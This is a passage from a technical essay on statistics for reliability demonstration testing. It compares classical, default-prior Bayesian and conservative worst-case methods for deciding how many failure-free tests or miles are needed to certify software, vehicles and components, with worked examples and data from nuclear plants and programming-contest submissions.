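For α = 0.05, the classical distance is 3.00/A kilometres. The Jeffreys prior reduces this to 1.92/A, which is 36% less, while a flat prior on the rate gives exactly the classical distance. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving. They accept that knowledge of earlier vehicles could justify it, but they know of no standard way to turn that knowledge into a prior, and small software changes can make the old record unrepresentative. They recommend the flat prior until a standard method exists.

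The principle of indifference is a weak argument for this prior because the prior it gives depends on the scale used. The error rate is a better argument. Swapping one default prior for another raises the chance of passing a system right at the limit from 5% to 15%, even though the car is the same.

Another option is a sequential test, which lets the engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. At a 1% error rate, it could require less distance than the classical minimum only if it rejected more than about 92% of the systems it was meant to accept. Its main advantage is that the engineers don't have to start over after a failure.

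Restarting the tests after a failure without repairing the product also gives a substandard product more chances to pass. A product with p just under 0.99 has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts at the 299-test plan, and a 91% chance in three attempts at the 58-test plan. Keeping the earlier failures in the calculation avoids this.

### The Bayesian reply

The pass rates above give the chance that a substandard product is approved. Someone about to use an approved product wants to know the chance that it is substandard, which also depends on what share of the products tested are substandard.

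If the success probabilities of 100,000 products follow the J-shaped prior, about 36,900 of the products have p below 0.99. About 63,300 products pass the 58 tests, and about 3,100 of those have p below 0.99. So 95% of the approved products meet the requirement, which matches the posterior probability. Products just under the threshold pass more than half the time, but most substandard products are far below it and fail.

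The guarantee holds only for that population. If p is instead uniformly distributed across the 100,000 products, about 1,700 pass the same 58 tests, and 55% of those are substandard (p below 0.99). The table gives this share for each combination of plan and population.

| Plan | Uniform population | Jeffreys population | J-shaped population | Half perfect, half uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 tests (uniform prior) | 5% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
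| 191 tests (Jeffreys) | 15% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 58 tests (J-shaped) | 55% | 28% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 16 tests (half on p = 1) | 84% | 57% | 13% | 5% |

Being too optimistic about the population is a worse mistake than being too pessimistic, because the assessor may then approve mostly bad products. Too much pessimism leads to a few hundred unnecessary tests and the rejection of some good products.

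The classical rule doesn't guarantee that approved products meet the standard either. If every product submitted had p = 0.985, about 1% would pass 299 tests, and all of those would be substandard. Coolen points out in *On some statistical aspects of software testing and reliability* that confidence levels describe how often a method gives the right answer over many uses, which is difficult to interpret in a particular case. He still thinks the principle is reasonable, since many people would be happy with a tool that works about 95 times in 100.

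The 56% and 85% pass rates show how heavily the J-shaped and point-mass priors rely on the claim that few products lie just below the threshold. The rates don't prove these priors wrong, but the claim needs support from data on real products.

### Consumer's risk in destructive testing

Quality inspectors distinguish the consumer's risk, which is the chance that a batch of unsatisfactory quality is accepted, from the specific consumer's risk, which is the chance that an accepted batch is unsatisfactory. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*, show how much the two can differ. They study tests that use up the items, such as germination tests on seeds, so only the untested remainder matters to the buyer.

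The international standard ISO 2859-2 is designed to keep the consumer's risk for the whole batch near 10%. One of its plans tests 50 items and accepts the batch if all conform. Bernburg and Klauenberg apply this plan to a batch of 90 and allow at most 2% of the 40 untested items to be bad, which means none can be. With a uniform prior on the number of bad items, the specific consumer's risk, here the probability that an accepted batch has at least one bad item among the 40, is 44%.

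This is the same problem as Broad's urn. Under a uniform prior, the chance that all 90 items conform after 50 have done so is 51/91, or 56%, which leaves a 44% risk that at least one of the remaining 40 does not. To reduce that risk to 10% under the same prior, the inspectors would have to destroy 81 of the 90 items. Under the Jeffreys prior, the risk of the original plan is 25%. Under a prior that assigns one half to "all conform" and spreads the rest uniformly, it is 0.9%.

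Bernburg and Klauenberg use the uniform prior for a fair comparison with the classical plans, and they say that a consumer may use a more informative one. The 44% therefore shows that the standard controls a different risk, but it's a poor estimate of how many accepted batches are bad unless batches with 90 bad items are as common as batches with none.

The consumer and the producer can also have different priors. The producer has an extra reason to want its own, because a failed demonstration is expensive. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, choose the number of tests by "assurance", the probability that the demonstration will succeed. They criticise the usual Bayesian risk criteria for mixing up the choice of test size with the later analysis, and they propose priors for both the design and the analysis. Suppose a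 regulator analyses the results with a uniform prior and so requires 298 successes. A manufacturer who believes the J-shaped prior would put the chance of passing at 54%, compared with 1 in 299 under the regulator's prior.

### Coverage near p = 1

Statisticians usually study these errors through coverage, which is how often the interval would contain a fixed p if the tests were repeated many times. The theorem that Berger and colleagues cite in favour of the Jeffreys prior holds p fixed while n grows. In certification, n grows because the requirement gets stricter, so the p of a borderline product rises too. Such a product is expected to fail about twice under the Jeffreys plan, however long the plan is, so its 15% pass rate does not fall towards 5%.

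In 2001 Brown, Cai and DasGupta compared several intervals for a proportion. Their Jeffreys interval excludes 2.5% of the posterior in each tail, except that the upper limit is 1 when there are no failures and the lower limit is 0 when there are no successes. Without that exception, coverage would fall to zero as p approached 0 or 1. Averaged over all values of p, coverage was very close to the intended 95% even in small samples, and they call the interval "a serious and credible candidate for practical use".

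However, coverage drops sharply in a narrow region near each extreme. For 1,000 tests, it drops to about 90% when q is just above 0.0025. Brown and colleagues traced the drop near p = 1 to the interval for a record without failures, whose lower limit is too high. After 30 successes in 30 trials, the limit is 0.920. They substitute the exact classical limit, 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.884 in this case. They therefore keep the Jeffreys interval for most results but replace it for the one result that certification requires.

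The uniform prior's one-sided bound has almost no such problem. The classical limit after n successes equals the uniform prior's limit after n - 1, so a product just below the uniform prior's 95% bound passes 1,000 tests 5.01% of the time. Brown and colleagues consider the classical Clopper-Pearson interval wasteful in general because its coverage is often well above 95%. That criticism is weaker for a plan that allows no failures, because a product exactly at the classical limit passes as often as the stated error rate permits.

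The Jeffreys interval's good average coverage is of little use to a certifier, because an even average over p gives only 0.1% of the weight to products with p above 0.999. Brown, Cai and DasGupta later studied averages over other distributions of p as well, in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002). The choice of distribution matters because any interval that contains 95% of the posterior averages exactly 95% coverage when the average is weighted by the prior, whether that prior is J-shaped or uniform.

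Most of these studies also concern two-sided intervals, whereas a certifier needs only a lower bound on p. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion*, a 2009 article in the *Journal of Official Statistics*, warns that good one-sided intervals can be even harder to construct because the distribution of the observed proportion is skewed. Errors at the two ends of a two-sided interval can offset each other in the total, but nothing offsets the error in a single lower bound.

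### Tests for a failure-free period

A bound on p gives little information about reliability over a long service life, so some plans aim directly at a period of use without failure. Rahrouh (2005) takes this approach in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a Durham thesis based partly on joint work with Frank Coolen and Pauline Coolen-Schrijner. Rahrouh puts a Beta prior on the failure probability and finds the smallest n such that a system that passes n test tasks without a failure has at least a target probability of then completing m tasks in use.

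Rahrouh prefers b = 1 and a = 0, for which that chance is n/(n+m). A 95% target for ten tasks then requires 190 tests. (The thesis gives 191, but 190/200 is exactly 95%.) The number rises to 385 with b = 2 and 579 with b = 3. When the number of tasks is random and Poisson-distributed with a mean of 10, b = 0.5 requires 93 tests and b = 0.1 only 16.

Rahrouh concludes from this sensitivity that any number of tests, however small, is sufficient for some value of b, and therefore advises against values below 1 for a demonstration, because the evidence should come from the test results and not from optimistic prior judgements. Rahrouh's thesis describes b as a number of imaginary failures that the real successes have to outweigh. This helps to explain why b matters so much, but it doesn't show that one imaginary failure is the right number. The stronger argument for b = 1 is that it keeps the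 classical error rate for a bound on p.

Applied to the running example, the same method gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of 10,000 trials without failure.

| Prior | Tests needed | Pass rate, p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 190,000 | under 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | about 92,600 | 0.01% |
| J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1) | about 14,900 | 22% |
| Half on p = 1, half uniform | 18 | 99.8% |

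A product with p = 0.9999 has only a 37% chance of completing the service life, yet it would almost always pass the 18 tests. Even the uniform prior does not limit the error rate for this kind of claim to 5%, since a product with just under a 95% chance of completing the service life passes the 190,000 tests 38% of the time. The plan meets its target on average because better products make up for worse ones.

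Rahrouh proves that a fixed number of tasks requires at least as many tests as a random number with the same mean. A Poisson distribution requires almost as many, but an unusual distribution can require far fewer. For a 95% target, exactly five tasks require 95 tests. If there is a 90% chance of no tasks and a 10% chance of 50, the mean is still five but 50 tests are enough. Fewer tests are needed because the system will probably have no tasks to fail, not because it is more reliable.

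A default prior that looks cautious for one type of task can require far more testing when engineers divide the same tasks into several types. For 100 tasks of a single type, a 95% target takes 1,900 tests with b = 1. If the engineers divide the tasks equally into two independent types and use b = 1 for each, the total rises to 3,850, and with four types it is 7,749, because each type adds its own imaginary failure. Setting b to 1/2 for each of two types, or 1/4 for each of four, brings the total back to about 1,900.

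Rare types need more tests than their frequency in use alone would give them. With b = 1 for every type, the best number of tests for each is roughly proportional to the square root of how often it occurs in use. Coolen's example is a program that receives 99% of its inputs from one group and 1% from another. Testing 100 inputs in those proportions would leave one test for the rare group, too few to show much about how the program handles it. The square-root rule would give that group about nine. Testers who use the rule must analyse the groups separately, because the pooled results no longer resemble actual use.

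Rahrouh also chooses the number of tests based on the cost of failure. If one test costs c and a failure in service costs C, the expected total cost for a single type of task with b = 1 and a = 0 is nc + Cm/(n+m). This is smallest when n + m is the square root of Cm/c. In the running example, if a failure costs as much as a million tests, the best plan has 90,000 tests and gives a 90% chance of completing the service life. The assessor then has to justify a cost figure instead of the 95% target, and Rahrouh acknowledges that this figure may be hard to determine when a failure could kill people.

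All of Rahrouh's plans assume that no test fails. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many demands are required when there are a few failures, and find that the choice of prior still matters a great deal. In their examples, conservative Bayesian inference requires roughly ten times as many demands as a Beta prior does.

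## Worst-case results when the prior is only partly known

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is more demanding than using a Beta prior because it assumes less. A Beta prior fixes the probability of every range of failure rates. With CBI, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance that the product is perfect. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement. CBI updates all of them on the test results and reports the lowest resulting probability of failure-free operation.

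Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that an expert could supply a complete prior for critical software. People who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas a software expert sees few products and rarely finds out how often they fail. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends CBI for a similar reason, warning that a uniform or Jeffreys prior adds unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent.

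### The worst case for a possibly perfect product

Suppose the assessor assigns a probability P to perfection but says nothing about the products that can fail. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the forecast is lowest when all those products share a single failure probability q.

To see why, take any distribution for the imperfect products, and let L be the average chance that one of them passes n tests. Replace them with identical products that have the same chance L of passing. Passing the n tests is then as strong evidence of perfection as before, but the chance that an imperfect product survives all n+N trials becomes L^((n+N)/n), which Hölder's inequality shows is the lowest possible for that L. The chance is higher when imperfect products differ, because the better ones are more likely to pass the first n tests, so those that pass are better than average.

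For example, with P = 0.5 and a J-shaped distribution for the imperfect products, 48% of the imperfect products pass 1,000 tests, and the forecast probability of no failures in the next 10,000 trials is 0.93. If every imperfect product instead fails about once in 1,350 trials, 48% of them still pass, but the forecast drops to 0.68.

The only thing left to choose is q. The worst-case forecast is the minimum over q of

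[P + (1-P)(1-q)^(n+N)] / [P + (1-P)(1-q)^n].

When the service life is as long as the test, so that N = n, this can be solved by hand. Writing u for (1-q)^n turns the forecast into

[P + (1-P)u²] / [P + (1-P)u].

At the minimum, the ratio equals the derivative of its numerator divided by the derivative of its denominator, which is 2u. Setting the forecast equal to 2u gives

(1-P)u² + 2Pu - P = 0,

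and the positive solution is u = √P/(1+√P). The lowest forecast is therefore

2√P/(1+√P).

After a period without failure, the worst-case probability of another failure-free period of the same length is 0.83 if the prior probability of perfection, P, is 0.5, and 0.97 if P is 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failure. If the assessor initially gave the system an even chance of being perfect, the chance of another failure-free year is above 80%, however likely the system would be to fail if it were imperfect.

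In the running example, N is ten times n, and the same steps lead to

10(1-P)u^11 + 11Pu^10 = P.

For P = 0.5, a numerical solution gives u = 0.747 and a forecast of 0.60. The worst imperfect product fails about once in 3,400 trials, so it has a 75% chance of passing the tests but only a 5% chance of completing the service life.

With the same P and a uniform distribution for the imperfect products, the forecast is 0.999. The gap is wider when P is small. If the probability of perfection is 0.01, the uniform distribution gives 0.92 and the worst case gives 0.02. With P = 0.5, reaching a 95% chance of completing the service life takes 18 tests under the uniform distribution and about 49,300 in the worst case. If the assessor can justify P = 0.9, the worst case requires about 3,200 tests.

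The forecast never falls below P. After the tests, the probability of perfection is P/(P+(1-P)u), which is at least P because u is at most 1, and a perfect product always completes its service life. As the service life grows, the worst-case forecast falls towards P. For a million further trials it is 0.502.

### How a pessimistic prior can give an optimistic forecast

Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of the uniform distribution deceptive. It looks pessimistic before testing because it assumes that an imperfect product fails half the time on average. But a product that bad would almost never pass, so even a short series of tests without failures makes the product seem perfect.

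The table gives the chance of completing 10,000 trials when P = 0.5 and every imperfect product has the failure probability shown.

| Failure probability if imperfect | Before any tests | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 3,400 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.99996 |
| Fails every time | 0.50 | 1 |

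An assessor who assumes that imperfect products fail once in 100 trials starts with a lower forecast of success than one who assumes once in 10,000. After the tests, the first is almost certain of success, while the second gives it a 70% chance. The imperfect products that lower the forecast most are those likely to pass the tests and then fail in service.

Which products those are depends on the claim. With P = 0.5 and 1,000 successes, the worst cases are as follows.

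| Claim | Worst failure probability if imperfect | Lowest probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The next trial succeeds | 1 in 780 | 0.9997 |
| The next 1,000 succeed | 1 in 1,100 | 0.83 |
| The next 10,000 succeed | 1 in 3,400 | 0.60 |
| The next million succeed | 1 in 132,000 | 0.502 |
| The product never fails | close to zero | 0.50 |

An assessor who uses the worst prior for the next trial to forecast 10,000 trials gets 0.78, which is too high. The worst prior for the claim of perfection is even less suitable. It makes the imperfect products so reliable that the tests can't distinguish them from perfect ones, but such products would also complete the service life, so the forecast is close to 1. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat the probability of perfection as a separate problem in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*.

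Applying the worst-case failure probability for the next trial, about 0.00028, to every later trial is safe but too pessimistic. It gives a 0.06 probability of no failures in 10,000 trials, when the true worst case is 0.60.

### A belief about a bound

CBI began with a different kind of belief, confidence that the probability of failure is below some bound. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine whether experts who are reasonably confident that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands can treat the weaker bound of 1 in 1,000 as certain. An argument of this kind seemed to arise during the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, about its protection software.

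Suppose an expert is 99% confident that q is at most 0.0005 and will say nothing more. Before testing, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability at q = 0.0005 and 1% at q = 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.010495.

This is 21 times the expert's bound, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. An expert would need 99.91% confidence that q is below 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain on this basis.

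A few successful demands greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure, because they rule out q = 1. The worst-case prior then puts its 1% on a lower failure probability that could still have produced the record. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.000573 after 50 successes and 0.000504 after 1,000. No amount of testing can take it below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to think q is lower than that, so the worst-case prior leaves the other 99% there.

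Bishop and colleagues accept that most experts would find this too conservative and would expect enough successes to support any claim, however strong. They suggest the expert could add a second, tighter bound, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. They prefer to let the expert assign a positive probability to perfection, which a simple design and formal verification might support.

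However, the solution Bishop and colleagues give for this case isn't always the worst case. Suppose the expert gives 50% to perfection, 49% to values of q between zero and 0.0005, and 1% to higher values. Bishop and colleagues put the whole 49% at 0.0005. But 10,000 successes mostly rule out that value, so their formula gives a 3-in-a-million chance of failure on the next demand. Putting the 49% at about 0.00013 gives a chance of 27 in a million.

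They also use their prior to calculate the probability of perfection, and conclude that enough successes can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. But that prior was chosen as the worst case for failure on the next demand. If the 49% of prior probability is placed at a failure probability very close to zero instead, the tests can raise the probability of perfection from 0.50 to no more than 0.505. Bishop and colleagues themselves warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different measure.

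### Autonomous vehicles and fatality-free miles

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply CBI to road tests of autonomous vehicles. They treat each mile as a trial that may involve a fatality. They assume that the chance of a fatality is the same for every mile and doesn't depend on what happened before, which requires that the vehicle and road conditions don't change. They defend this assumption only as a first approximation, and use it partly to compare their results with a widely cited RAND Corporation study.

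The claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The developers aim for a rate 100 times lower. Before the road tests, the assessor has some confidence θ that they have met this goal, based, for example, on simulation or on verification of a simple backup system that can stop the vehicle. The assessor is also sure that the rate can't be below one fatality per 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine can always fail.

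For a bound on the fatality rate, the worst prior puts θ at the developers' goal and the rest just above the human rate. No vehicle in this prior falls between the two. If b is the human rate and ε is the goal, the number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately

log(19(1-θ)/θ) / (b-ε),

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5% and the logarithm is natural.

| Basis for the claim | Fatality-free miles needed |
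|---|---|
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| RAND's classical calculation | 275 million |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

A uniform prior gives almost the same figure as RAND. A worst-case analysis can therefore require fewer miles than a default prior, because it also uses the assessor's confidence in the design. The two requirements are equal when θ is about 0.49.

An assessor with θ = 0.9 is already 90% sure of the claim before road testing begins, so the 69 million miles raise that confidence only to 95%. An assessor with θ = 0.95 would need no miles. As in the work by Bishop and colleagues, testing also can't support any bound tighter than the developers' goal.

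To show with 95% confidence that the fatality rate is below 4.12 per billion miles, an assessor who has seen one fatality needs 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 3.88 billion under CBI with θ = 0.9. After a fatality, the worst prior moves the 90% prior probability down to the lowest permitted rate, because a vehicle that safe would almost certainly not have had a fatality. The required mileage therefore depends on that lower limit. Raising the limit from one fatality per 10^15 miles to one per 10^12 would reduce the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion.

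Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of the vehicle after the old one has driven 69 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the claim needs no more driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The assessor's 90% confidence was in the old design, and it applies to the new version only through the judgement that the new version is no worse.

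### Beliefs about several ranges

Salako and Muhammad solve the forecasting problem for any number of stated beliefs. The assessor divides the possible values of q into ranges and gives each a probability. They show that the worst prior puts each range's probability at a single point. There is a simple rule for finding this prior when the record has no failures.

Let φ be the worst-case forecast. Adding a few products with failure probability q to the mixture lowers the forecast roughly in proportion to

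(1-q)^n × [φ - (1-q)^N].

The first factor is the chance that such a product passes the tests, and the second is the amount by which its chance of completing service falls short of the forecast. The damage is greatest at a value y where

(1-y)^N = φn/(n+N).

The worst-case prior places each range's probability as close to y as the range allows, which is the upper end of a range below y, the lower end of a range above y, and y itself in the range that contains it. Because φ and y depend on each other, one solves for both together. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case with a point mass at zero and one range covering everything else. In the running example, φ = 0.60 gives y = 0.00029, as before.

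Further beliefs can raise the forecast considerably. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% chance that the product is perfect and can also justify a 40% chance that it is imperfect but fails less than once in 10,000 trials. That leaves 10% for anything worse. The worst-case prior puts the 40% at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the 10% at about 1 in 3,600, which gives a forecast of 0.68. If the assessor can justify the same 40% for a failure rate below one in a million trials, the forecast is 0.92.

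As the ranges become narrower, the worst-case forecast approaches the forecast from a complete prior. With only a few ranges, it can be far lower, even if their probabilities come from that prior. Salako and Muhammad keep only the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges, with boundaries at one in a million and 1 in 10,000. A 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands then requires 46,861 successes, compared with 4,602 under the full uniform prior.

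The difference comes from the top range, which holds 99.99% of the probability. The uniform prior puts most of that on products that fail more than once in 100 demands, and these soon fail a test. The worst prior puts all of it on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200 demands, which only tens of thousands of successes can make unlikely.

### Tests that are not independent

All these results assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption by using a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the overall failure probability q and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. When λ equals q, the trials are independent. When λ is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. The chance of n successes in a row is

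(1-q) × [1 - (1-λ)q/(1-q)]^(n-1).

In the extreme case of λ = 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so a product that fails on 10% of trials overall has a 90% chance of passing any number of tests.

The possibility that tests are positively correlated can eventually reverse the effect of a clean record. Salako and Zhao consider assessors who use ordinary Beta priors for q but allow a 5% chance of positive correlation. The assessors' worst-case confidence that q is below 1 in 10,000 at first rises with each success, much as it would for independent tests, but then peaks and falls towards zero. This is because independent trials with any positive failure probability would eventually produce a failure, whereas perfectly correlated trials could all succeed. The prior chance of negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate, makes no visible difference.

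Even a slight doubt that the tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on q. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate a 99% upper bound on q after 100,000 successes, for an assessor whose stated beliefs go no lower than 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound is 0.000047. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the bound is 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

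Possible correlation between tests does less damage if the product might be perfect, because a perfect product would pass any number of tests. With independent tests, the 99% confidence bound is then 0.000037. For an assessor who assigns a probability of 70% to perfection and 0.35% to positive correlation, the formula gives about 0.000044. But if the same assessor assigns 5% to positive correlation, the worst-case confidence in any small bound can't rise above about 93%, however many tests the product passes.

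A few failures can help, because they rule out the extreme case in which every later test repeats the first result. Salako and Zhao show that after a few early failures, a long enough run of successes can sometimes bring confidence in a bound close to certainty. With the same prior beliefs and no failures, confidence would have kept shrinking. Getting close to certainty may take a very large number of tests, though, and if the prior belief in correlation is strong enough, no number of successes will achieve it.

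These results concern bounds on q, but a forecast of failure-free service behaves differently under the same model. After a success, the probability that a product fails on the next trial is (1-λ)q/(1-q), and it stays at that value until the first failure. A run of successes therefore looks like a run of independent trials with that failure probability, and the worst-case forecast in the running example stays at about 0.60. A product with λ = 1 that has passed its tests will also complete its service life, even though its q is high.

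This holds only if service continues the same sequence under the same conditions. Salako and Zhao suggest that a suspicious run of successes may mean that the test cases were too easy or that the checks missed failures. Either way, the run could end as soon as the product enters service, and the 0.60 would then be too high. They also point out that the Klotz model can't represent correlation that changes over time or links trials far apart, so it would miss the faults that depend on a date or a counter.

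### Whether worst-case priors are too severe

Nobody believes that all imperfect products have a failure rate of exactly one in 3,400 trials. The worst prior also changes with the question. It gives imperfect products a failure rate of one in 1,100 trials when the service life is 1,000 trials, and one in 132,000 when it is a million. Each worst-case answer is valid, but together they don't describe one person's beliefs about one product.

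Salako and Muhammad reply that the worst prior is an interpretation of the evidence that the assessor has given no reason to reject. It isn't meant to describe the assessor's beliefs, which consist only of the stated probabilities. If the prior leads to an unacceptable forecast, the assessor should look for evidence that rules it out.

The most extreme result occurs when the assessor has stated only a probability of perfection. A single failure during testing then reduces the worst-case forecast to zero, however many tests succeed, because the failure rules out perfection and the assessor has stated no belief that rules out a product that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss this result as too conservative, and advise the assessor to justify beliefs about at least three ranges of q. Strigini and Povyakalo regard the drop to zero as realistic, because when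 a product with a reputation for being free of design faults suffers a failure that might be due to one, engineers normally withdraw it and investigate.

The reply is less convincing for a product with 999 successes and one failure. Those results make it absurd to suppose that the product nearly always fails, and almost any assessor would say so if asked. The worst-case estimate is zero because the assessor was not asked. Zero is a poor estimate of this product's reliability, and getting it is a good reason to go back to the assessor for more beliefs.

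Strigini and Povyakalo concede that deliberate pessimism is a "two-edged sword" that "may make the prediction useless". Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, notes that when a worst-case result falls short of the target, the assessor can't tell whether the product is inadequate or the method too pessimistic. Popov also finds that the assumptions behind a conservative assessment can prove implausible under scrutiny, and the assessor may then have to accept a less conservative assessment to make them more plausible.

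Worst-case results can also be too optimistic, because they cover only the priors that the chosen model allows. Popov shows this for a protection system with two software channels, which fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Earlier CBI work treated such a system as a single unit and ignored failures of one channel that the other covered. Popov models the channels separately and finds that the simpler treatment can give a more optimistic forecast, even when no failures have occurred.

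In robust Bayesian analysis, an older and closely related field, analysts report the highest answer as well as the lowest. In the running example with P = 0.5, the forecasts range from 0.60 to almost 1. The width of that range shows how much a reassuring figure such as 0.999 depends on assumptions about imperfect products. An assessor who has good reasons for a particular distribution should use it, as Strigini and Povyakalo themselves say.

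The lower figure is most useful when it meets the regulator's requirement. If a regulator requires only an even chance of completing the service life, an assessor who can justify P = 0.5 has met the requirement without defending any distribution for the imperfect products. If the regulator requires 90%, the result of 0.60 shows only that a 50% probability of perfection and 1,000 successes are not enough, not that the product is unsafe. A pessimistic figure is also not always the cautious one, as the newborn-screening case showed.

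CBI still takes P as given. With 1,000 successes, raising P from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the worst-case forecast from 0.60 to 0.93, so the assessor has to justify P with evidence from outside the tests. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues look for this evidence in the operating records of earlier, similar systems.

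## Data on how failure probabilities are spread across real products

The J-shaped and point-mass priors both assume that many products are extremely reliable and that few fall just short of the requirement. An assessor can check this against the records of comparable products, but the published records differ from one another. Diesel generators at nuclear plants mostly give values of b near or above 1. Small programs written to a common specification give values far below 1, and a point mass fits some of those populations better than any Beta distribution does.

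### Fitting a prior to earlier products

Empirical Bayes treats the failure probabilities q of similar products as draws from one common distribution, estimates that distribution from the products' records, and uses it as the prior for the next product. *Bayesian Analysis of Component Failure Data* (Shultis, Tillman and colleagues, 1979) applied the method to the emergency diesel generators of 25 US nuclear plants, counting a failure each time a generator did not start on demand.

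Four of the plants had engines made by ALCO. Their records were 0 failures in 13 starts, 2 in 95, 2 in 51 and 2 in 35, so the observed failure rates were 0, 0.021, 0.039 and 0.057. These rates have a mean m of 0.0294 and a variance v of 0.00060. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has

b = m²(1-m)/v - m = 1.36 and a = b(1-m)/m = 45.1.

(Shultis and colleagues swap the letters, so their a is the b used here.) With this prior, the chance of completing the next 10,000 trials without failure after 1,000 successes is 0.04, less than half the 0.09 under the uniform prior.

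This calculation treats all the variation in the observed rates as real differences between plants, although with so few starts some of it must be chance. Shultis and colleagues also tried two methods that allow for chance, and neither found any spread among the ALCO engines. A single failure probability of 6/194, or 0.031, fits the four records well enough. Taken literally, that result puts the whole prior on q = 0.031, so the forecast for 10,000 trials is practically zero and no number of successes can raise it.

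To compare the methods, they drew 6,500 artificial sets of failure records from known Beta distributions. They recommend the simple method used above because it always gave usable values, while the other two sometimes gave no solution or absurdly large parameters. With 20 or fewer products, though, every method overestimated the parameters on average, so a handful of records isn't enough to estimate b accurately for a long forecast.

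### Nuclear plant components

The table gives the fitted b for the diesel engines, grouped by manufacturer.

| Engines | Plants | b, simple method | b, moments allowing for chance | b, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 13 | 0.93 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Fairbanks | 4 | 1.39 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| ALCO | 4 | 1.36 | no spread found | no spread found |
| Four other makers | 4 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

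For the three groups with a single maker, b is close to 1 or higher, which does not support a J-shape. Only the mixed group has a b well below 1, largely because of one plant whose engines failed 7 times in 17 starts. The other three plants had failure rates between 1% and 5%. A Beta distribution can cover the range across all four plants only if b is small. The fit with b = 0.21 implies that 6% of such engines fail less than once in a million starts. That figure comes from the shape of the Beta distribution rather than from data on extremely reliable engines, since all four plants had recorded failures.

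A small fitted b is therefore weak evidence for a J-shaped prior unless the records include products reliable enough to test the prior's shape near q = 0.

Similar fits exist for valves, pumps, circuit breakers and many other components. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) describes how Idaho National Laboratory handles empirical Bayes fits with b below 0.3. The analysts thought these distributions were too wide to be credible. At first they raised b to 0.3 and kept the mean. They now switch to a distribution based on the Jeffreys prior whenever the mean failure probability is more than 10,000 times the 5th percentile.

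The J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1) would fail that check by a huge margin, because its mean failure probability is 0.09 and its 5th percentile is about 1 in 10 trillion. However, the check is a judgement about what is credible, and the analysts needed it because fits to real records had produced such distributions.

Fitted priors also go out of date. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says studies indicate that plant performance has improved since the 1980s and early 1990s. Ma and colleagues generally use only records from 2006 to 2020.

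### Thousands of programs for one specification

Software offers much larger samples. The Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid, publishes programming problems and automatically checks the programs people submit as solutions. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used a collection of more than 2.5 million of these programs, written to about 1,500 specifications. He ran the programs for selected problems on his own test inputs, usually 2,500 or 10,000 per problem.

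For a problem called "3n+1" he kept each author's first attempt and dropped programs that got every input wrong. That left 11,519 programs in C and C++:

- 5,368 (47%) had no failures.
- 250 (2%) failed on at most 10% of the inputs.
- 5,901 (51%) failed on more than 10% of the inputs.

The J-shaped prior with b = 0.1 fits these figures badly. It would put nearly 40% of the programs in the middle group, those that fail visibly but on at most a tenth of inputs. A Beta distribution could match the observed 2% only with b below 0.01, and such a distribution is hard to distinguish from a point mass. The prior that puts half its probability on perfection and spreads the rest uniformly fits much better, predicting about 5%.

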